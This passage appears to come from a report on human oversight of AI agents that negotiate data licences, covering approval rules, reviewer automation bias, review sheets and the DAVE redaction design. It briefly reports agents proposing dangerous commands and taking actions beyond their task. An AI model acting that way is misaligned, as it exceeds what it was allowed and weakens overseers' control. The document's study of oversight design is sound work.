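The loss in this calculation depends little on the price. A month of averages for one road might sell for €300, but if the agent has included the right to train models on every later update, the haulier could lose far more than it was paid. A rule that sends only expensive deals to a manager would miss this one. Removing sign-off is justified when little can go wrong, but a low price is weak evidence of that.

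The third complaint is that approvals turn into a formality. A manager who has approved 200 sound deals may approve the next one without reading it. Approving a deal unread can be worse than having no approval step, because it delays the deal, reassures everyone and puts a director's signature on whatever terms the agents produced.

The risk that managers will approve deals carelessly is a strong objection to sending every deal to a person. It is a weaker objection to sending five a week, each with a stated reason for the referral. It also applies to having managers approve a mandate instead, since they can sign a mandate as carelessly as a deal, and a careless mandate affects every deal that follows.

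### Data that nobody can recall

The strongest reason to keep a person in the approval process is that copying data is irreversible. Once the buyer has the raw traces, the haulier cannot make the buyer's staff forget which warehouses its lorries visit, or be sure that no copies remain. By contrast, the companies can correct an invoice if the haulier charges too little, and can sometimes end a bad contract and settle the damage with money.

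Wrongly releasing data is therefore a worse mistake than wrongly withholding them. A haulier that withholds data on Monday can usually still sell them on Tuesday, but it cannot undo a release. Even if the two mistakes were equally likely, the haulier should accept many short delays to avoid one release that it would regret for years.

The argument has limits, because a manager's signature doesn't make a release reversible and helps only if she notices a problem that the code didn't detect. If she has only the agent's summary and it omits the training rights, her approval adds no protection. Some data are also harmless to release. Hourly averages over hundreds of lorries on a busy motorway, for example, reveal little about any customer, so it hardly matters that the haulier can't take them back.

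The haulier can also reduce the harm without requiring another approval. It can send one month of data before the other eleven, or let the buyer run its calculations inside the haulier's systems. Either way, a manager who discovers a mistake in the second week can still keep most of the data from leaving the haulier's systems.

For the buyer, the step that is hard to undo often comes after delivery. The map maker can delete a file it should not have bought, but if it has already trained its planner on the file, it may have to retrain without it. A buyer's second check therefore belongs between receiving the data and using them, which the protocol does not cover.

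It is better for a manager to approve the settled terms than to rely on a single check at the start of the transfer. A check at that point can still stop an irreversible release, but a manager who finds a problem then may have to choose between a breach of contract and a harmful release. Sensitive data also need a check before the transfer to confirm that the file contains what the contract describes. If the file turns out to contain drivers' names, the haulier should hold it back even at the risk of a claim.

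### Repeated errors and a person to answer for them

A sales manager's misjudgment usually affects one deal, but an agent with a wrong figure in its mandate repeats the error until someone corrects the figure. The mistyped training cost left the haulier €7,000 worse off than the right package would have. The agents could settle twenty similar deals in a morning, for a total loss of €140,000.

A person who read the first deal might have noticed that the haulier was selling training rights remarkably cheaply. That is a good reason to read the first few deals under each new mandate, but a much weaker reason to read the two hundredth. If the manager who typed the wrong cost also reviews the deals, she may compare each price with the same wrong number and approve it. An automatic stop after a set number of deals limits the damage even if nobody is paying attention.

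The remaining argument for having a person sign each deal is that someone must answer for the result. Turkmayali's human steward has this role, but the organisation answers for its agent whether or not anyone signs. Internally, the person who approved the mandate can take responsibility for the deals made under it. Someone who must sign 200 deals a day cannot properly exercise that responsibility. Accountability therefore requires a named owner who can change the mandate and stop the agent, but does not by itself require that owner to sign each deal.

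These arguments support approval by exception for a company that sells many similar licences, and approval of every deal for a company that sells a few unusual ones. The haulier that sells one depot licence a month has little to gain from automating the final approval. If it starts to sell forty a month, it needs a rule for deciding which ones a person must approve.

### A sorting rule for the haulage trade

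For three-month licences on one depot's lorries, the haulier could use this rule:

```
if the deal breaks a hard limit:                    refuse
else if it grants training rights:                  ask a person
else if the code cannot rule out personal data:     ask a person
else if the price is outside the package's band:    ask a person
else:                                               accept
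```

A person also reviews any missing or unfamiliar term. The code has to read the full text that would enter the agreement, because an agent's summary of the terms may contain the mistake the rule should catch.

Each package needs its own price band. The haulier sets the bands at €8,000 to €15,000 for hourly data and €15,000 to €28,000 for ten-minute data. The maximums matter as well as the minimums, because a buyer that offers €60,000 for hourly averages may have misplaced a digit or found a use for the data that the haulier hasn't thought of.

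To rule out personal data, the code checks that each average covers at least ten lorries, which is already a hard limit, and that every column is on a list the managers have approved. One-minute data always go to a person for approval.

| Settled terms | Price | Training rights | Personal data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly averages | €10,000, in the band | No | Ruled out | Accept automatically |
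| Ten-minute averages with training | €32,000 | Yes | Ruled out | A person decides |
| Ten-minute averages, split by driving team | €21,000, in the band | No | Not ruled out | A person decides |

The hourly deal earns the haulier €5,000 above its cost and reveals little, so the agent sends the agreement at once.

The haulier would gain €10,000 from the deal with training rights. The manager notices that selling ten-minute data without training rights at a price of €20,000 would bring the same gain and leave those rights unsold. She tells the agent to offer that package instead. According to the values in the earlier table, the buyer would gain €10,000 from this package, compared with €6,000 from the original deal, so referring the deal to the manager improves the result for both companies.

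The split by driving team passes the code's lorry count, but one team's averages cover a dozen lorries and only two drivers. The rule catches this only because the team column is not on the approved list. The manager removes the column and lets the agent renegotiate the price.

The rule would still miss some bad deals. If someone mistakenly enters €800 as the bottom of the hourly band, the agent may accept €1,000 for data that costs €5,000 to supply, losing €4,000 each time. A buyer that discovers the rule could also split one sensitive purchase into several ordinary ones. The haulier can limit both problems by stopping automatic acceptance after five deals, or after two with the same buyer, until a manager reviews them together. At €4,000 per deal, the typing error would then cost at most €20,000 before someone has a chance to find it.

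The map maker needs its own rule, which it checks before its connector sends a request or an acceptance. It might buy automatically if the price is below €25,000, it does not already hold the data, and the licence permits every use it plans. Under the last condition, even the haulier's most ordinary deal could need a person's approval, because the planner's nightly updates may count as training.

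Finally, the framework contract has to allow automatic deals. The clause in the previous section requires two people to sign every contract, so the agents could settle the terms of the hourly deal, but it would not be binding until both people signed. The companies could add an exception that makes acceptance by both systems the final commitment for licences below €30,000 that grant no training rights and contain no personal data. The haulier need not disclose its narrower price bands.

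## Reviewing a negotiated deal before and after signature

The haulier's sorting rule sends some deals to a manager, which helps only if she can find any faults in them. She has to understand what each term lets the buyer do, see the exact text that will enter the agreement, and have time to read it. She also has to be free to refuse a deal that the sales team wants. Before relying on her, the haulier can test her with ten finished deals, three of which contain a planted fault, and count how many faults she finds and how many sound deals she refuses.

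### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Most evidence on reviewers comes from other kinds of work, such as supervising coding agents or checking medical advice. Much of it concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

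*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the vendor Anthropic, reports one of the worst results for human approval. It describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

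Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. The check missed 116 commands and the testers refused only 6 of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a manager who has to answer for a real contract may well be more careful. Anthropic also reports that its users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, or people may read one whole proposal more carefully than a stream of small requests.

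People also share data too readily. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people to train an imaginary assistant to share their personal data. Each person answered 20 permission questions. Five of these included data that the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that this could happen. In all, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. (The paper also gives a figure of 82.8%, apparently for questions in which the assistant asked only for what it needed.)

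Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that about 90% of participants shared unneeded data in at least some scenarios. In the paper itself, 97% did so at least once, and 90% did so in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it did not. A reviewer therefore needs to see why the buyer wants each item, although even that may not prevent oversharing.

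Rules set in advance can also fail to protect people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading the participants' bank transactions, went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

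It is unclear why the second group was more permissive. Yan added some of its members later without random assignment, and the comparison covers only the actions that led to a question. But the result is a warning for the haulier, whose sorting rule also relies mostly on questions. If the managers already know they would refuse something, they should make it a hard limit.

Reviewers were more sceptical in other studies. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI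 was right, so it does not follow that the experts caught 93% of the AI's mistakes.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is a closer comparison for the haulier. Its reviewers used AI to check legal cases one requirement at a time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either the AI or unassisted people. Reviewing was their main task, whereas a permission request interrupts someone who is doing something else. That may explain much of the difference between these reviewers and Anthropic's testers.

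Knowing the industry is not enough either. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that recruitment and banking professionals followed an AI's advice just as often whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair.

Faults are also easier to miss when they are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Reading a contract differs from searching an image, but if only one deal in fifty is bad, a manager may similarly stop expecting to find any.

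The haulier can keep adding planted faults to the manager's queue, provided that the planted deals can never reach a real connector. It should not treat her score as exact, because *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted faults can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones. The same paper also shows that overstating an agent's reliability can do harm. When reviewers were told that a drafting system made errors 3% of the time instead of the true 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When reviewers knew the true rate, no wrong figures got through. The reviewers were apparently language models, so the size of the effect may differ in people. Even so, it would be unwise to quote a vendor's 95% agreement rate to the manager.

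### A one-page review sheet

A review sheet puts what the manager needs on one page, with the full policy attached. Suppose the haulier's standard offer for the depot licence is ten-minute averages for three months at €20,000, for route planning only. The agents have settled on a version with training rights for €32,000. The sheet could look like this:

| Heading | Entry for this deal |
|---|---|
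| Changes from the standard offer | Added: the right to train models. Removed: the signed deletion report. Price: €32,000 instead of €20,000. |
| Rights granted | The map maker may plan routes with the averages for three months and train models on them. It may keep using those models afterwards. It may not pass on the averages. |
| Distance from the limits | Price is €10,000 above the estimated cost of €22,000, which includes €12,000 for training rights (last changed on 3 September). Smallest group in any average: 11 lorries. Limit: 10. |
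| Rejected alternatives | Same data without training for €20,000, rejected by the haulier's agent; estimated gain also €10,000. One-minute data with training for €44,000, rejected by the buyer. |
| What cannot be undone | The haulier cannot retrieve copies of the data, or remove what a model has learned from them. |

Code should produce the first entry by comparing the complete policy with the standard offer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal drafting, points out that a document does not show what is missing from it. A manager who read only the settled policy would not see that the deletion report was missing. The comparison reveals this omission because the standard offer includes the report, but it would not reveal any term absent from both.

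The effect of the rights should be described in plain words. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31, the approval request showed a command rather than what the command would do to the files. In 80, users had let the software approve actions automatically, often because they faced so many requests. A manager who has to approve raw ODRL faces much the same problem as the users who were shown commands.

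The sheet shows the estimated cost of the training rights and when someone last changed it, because the distance from the limits is accurate only if the figures used to calculate it are. For the deal with the mistyped cost, the sheet would have shown a comfortable €13,000 above cost. The manager would have had a better chance of catching the error if she had also seen the training rights listed at €2,000, "changed yesterday from €12,000".

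Among the rejected alternatives, she sees the package without training rights, which she preferred when she turned this deal down earlier. The last heading follows *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, which recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be reversed.

The sheet leaves out the agent's recommendation and its reasons. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when an AI was wrong, people who saw its judgement together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help. Seeing the judgement alone had no statistically significant effect.

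Sources can make wrong advice more convincing too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an assistant that cited its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but some who were right at first switched after seeing a wrong answer from the assistant. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the assistant's, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Still, an agent's note that training rights are "standard in this market", with a link, could persuade a manager to approve a deal she would otherwise have refused.

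The manager should also form her own view before she sees the agent's result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research suggesting that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first. The sheet could hide the price, the estimated cost and the alternatives until she has written down the least she would accept for these rights. If she writes €30,000, the mistyped deal at €25,000 stands out, even though it satisfies every number in the mandate.

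She should then accept or reject each change separately. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) sometimes kept approving an agent's work while checking only whether the final result ran. A similar check would not reveal bad terms in a data licence, because the file arrives and opens normally either way.

### Reading 1,900 deals a month

Careful review takes time. Suppose a large data provider starts 2,000 negotiations a month and 95% of them settle. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,900 deals takes about 317 hours a month, which is full-time work for about two people. If 2% of the deals are faulty, the reviewers have to find 38 bad deals among the 1,900.

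The company could instead read one deal in ten, chosen at random. That would take 32 hours, but the reviewers would see only about 4 of the 38 faulty deals.

Or it could have code check every deal and send only the exceptions to a person. Suppose the code flags 30 of the 38 faulty deals, and also flags 5% of the sound ones by mistake. The reviewers then have 123 deals to read. The last column below assumes that they notice four out of five faults in the deals they see:

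| Method | Deals a person reads | Hours a month | Faulty deals a person sees | Faulty deals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every deal | 1,900 | 317 | 38 | 30 |
| One in ten at random | 190 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Exceptions found by code | 123 | 21 | 30 | 24 |

If a reviewer's time costs €80 an hour, reading every deal costs about €24,000 a month more than reading only the exceptions and stops six more faulty deals, at about €4,000 each. This is worth paying if an average faulty deal does more harm than that, but the table probably overstates the benefit of full review. Reviewers reading every deal would find a fault in one out of fifty, whereas about a quarter of the exceptions are faulty. If faults are easier to miss when they are rare, these reviewers will notice fewer than four out of five.

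Random checks stop few individual faulty deals, but they are good at finding repeated mistakes. If all 38 faulty deals have the same cause, such as one wrong figure in the mandate, a random tenth of deals has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Once a reviewer recognises one faulty deal, the company can search for the others. But if reviewers notice only 13.6% of the faults they see, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of discovering the problem that month falls to about 41%.

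Automated flagging can miss consequential changes, so the company should also read some of the deals that the code passed. Reading a random tenth of them adds about 178 reviews, for a total of 50 hours a month. With eight faulty deals among the 1,777 that the code passed, the sample would contain at least one in most months but none in many others, so a single month with no faulty deals in the sample is weak evidence that the code missed none.

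The company can also use the rule behind the haulier's 3,000 clean test runs to decide when to stop reviewing sampled deals of a given kind. According to *Counting the Bandages*, a company that can tolerate a fault rate of *q* needs roughly 3/*q* clean reviews of that kind of deal. For a rate of 0.5%, that is 600 reviews, or more than three months of samples. The rule assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any fault, and the count restarts whenever the model or mandate changes.

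### Approved terms that nobody carries out

The wrong data can still be sent after a manager approves the right terms. In the deal with averages split by driving team, the manager agreed to sell only if the team column was removed. Suppose both companies sign a new agreement that requires the haulier to anonymise the data this way before delivery. The haulier's connector checks that the buyer has a valid agreement and then sends the file. The file will still contain the team column if nobody has changed the program that creates it.

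A connector controls whether a transfer happens, but not what the transferred data contains. If a machine-readable policy includes a duty to prepare the data, managers may assume that the software enforces it. Engineers see that the connector accepts the policy and may assume that someone else prepares the data. The records would show a signed agreement and a successful transfer even if nobody had prepared it.

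The review sheet therefore needs one more heading, which names whoever carries out each duty:

| Duty | Who or what carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the driving-team column | The haulier's export program | Before the file reaches the connector |
| Average over at least ten lorries | The same program, which stops if a group is too small | Before the file reaches the connector |
| Delete the file after three months | The map maker's data manager, who sends a signed report | After the licence ends |

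If the sheet lists the connector as performing a duty that changes or deletes data, somebody should check whether the connector has an added component to do this. The haulier can test the first duty by putting an invented team name into a test file, sending the file through a test connector and searching for the name in the data that arrives. It should repeat the test whenever somebody changes the export program.

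### What DAVE adds

*DAVE* (Brinkhege and Menon, February 2026) describes a design that would extend the policy's control to the content the provider discloses. According to the paper, data-space policies mostly apply to whole documents or datasets, so a provider has to share all of a document, withhold it or redact it by hand. In the proposed design, the provider keeps the documents, and a language model answers the consumer's questions about them.

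Suppose the haulier has 400 reports on late deliveries. The map maker wants to know which junctions cause delays, but the reports also name drivers and customers. DAVE would work like this:

1. The two connectors negotiate an agreement as usual. DAVE then records who is asking, about which documents, for what purpose and under which rules.
2. It refuses questions that clearly ask for forbidden information, such as a list of drivers.
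3. It searches only the passages that the policy allows it to disclose, so the model does not see the rest.
4. The model drafts an answer, with the policy's rules included in its instructions.
5. Separate checks search the draft for names and for long passages copied from the reports. The system then releases the answer, edits it, asks for a new draft or refuses.

Brinkhege and Menon call this "virtual redaction" because it hides sensitive information each time a question is asked and leaves the documents unchanged. They treat the model as partly untrusted and do not rely on it to follow its instructions. If the system cannot determine whether a passage may be disclosed, it withholds it.

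The paper's prototype connects a question-answering service for PDF files to Eclipse connectors, but the paper states that the policy-based search and the final checks for leaks exist only as a design. It does not measure whether the full system would reduce forbidden disclosures, or how many legitimate questions it would refuse. The design does not guarantee that nothing will leak, and a patient buyer might still work out a customer's name from several permitted answers.

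DAVE also depends on the negotiated policy matching what the provider wants. If the agents dropped the ban on customer names and the manager missed it, the system would have no rule against disclosing them, so the review sheet is still needed. DAVE doesn't suit every sale either. A map maker whose planner needs every ten-minute average still needs the file, and the haulier has to prepare it correctly.

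### Records, termination and later reviews

Some mistakes will appear only after the data have gone. The haulier then has three main tools, none of which can bring the data back:

| Tool | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Uncertainty about who approved which text; the search for other deals with the same fault | Ignorance of what the buyer did on its own machines |
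| Termination | Future deliveries, and the buyer's right to continue using the data | Copies the buyer has kept, or what a model has learned |
| Periodic re-review | Errors in the mandate, the standard offer and later files | Data already released, or a signed contract the buyer will not change |

Turkmayali writes that data-space infrastructure records who exchanged what, for what purpose and under which policies. That record would let the haulier prove that the map maker received the ten-minute file under an agreement that banned training. But the recorded purpose is the one the map maker declared, and a log of the transfer does not show whether the map maker later trained a model on the file.

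The haulier should also keep the review sheet, the manager's decision on each change and the version of the mandate used for the deal. If it discovers that the mandate listed the wrong cost for training rights for a week in September, it can find every deal that used that figure. Without the mandate version, somebody would have to reread every deal.

Termination is most useful when the haulier delivers the data in parts, because it stops the remaining deliveries. If the haulier sent everything on the first day, termination ends only the buyer's permission to use it. The contract also has to list the haulier's grounds for termination, such as a missing deletion report or a refused inspection, because the haulier may not be able to add them once a dispute has begun.

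Mayer Brown's *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests how to extend these rights beyond the original file. For contracts with suppliers of AI agents, the law firm recommends that confidentiality clauses cover the inferences and conclusions an agent draws from the data, and that sensitive outputs be returned or destroyed when the contract ends. A data licence could similarly require the map maker to withdraw any model it trained in breach of the contract. The map maker may resist because retraining is expensive. The haulier would still depend on the map maker to comply, but would have a specific demand to take to court.

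A deal that was safe when the manager signed it can become unsafe, so it needs later reviews. Suppose a customer opens a warehouse on a road that the haulier's lorries did not previously use. Every average for that road covers at least ten lorries, so the code passes it, even though all of them are visiting the same customer. A manager who checks a recent file every three months could notice this and, if the contract allows it, remove the road from later files. The buyer would still have the earlier files, which show how busy the warehouse is.

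The haulier should check its other contracts at the same review. Mayer Brown notes that a clause allowing employees to use a third party's information does not necessarily allow an AI agent to index it, store it in memory or process it autonomously. For example, a customer may have given the haulier its delivery schedule only so that dispatchers could plan the lorries. If the haulier's agent has used that schedule to decide which averages to sell, the haulier may have breached its contract with the customer, even if the map maker has fully complied with the data licence.
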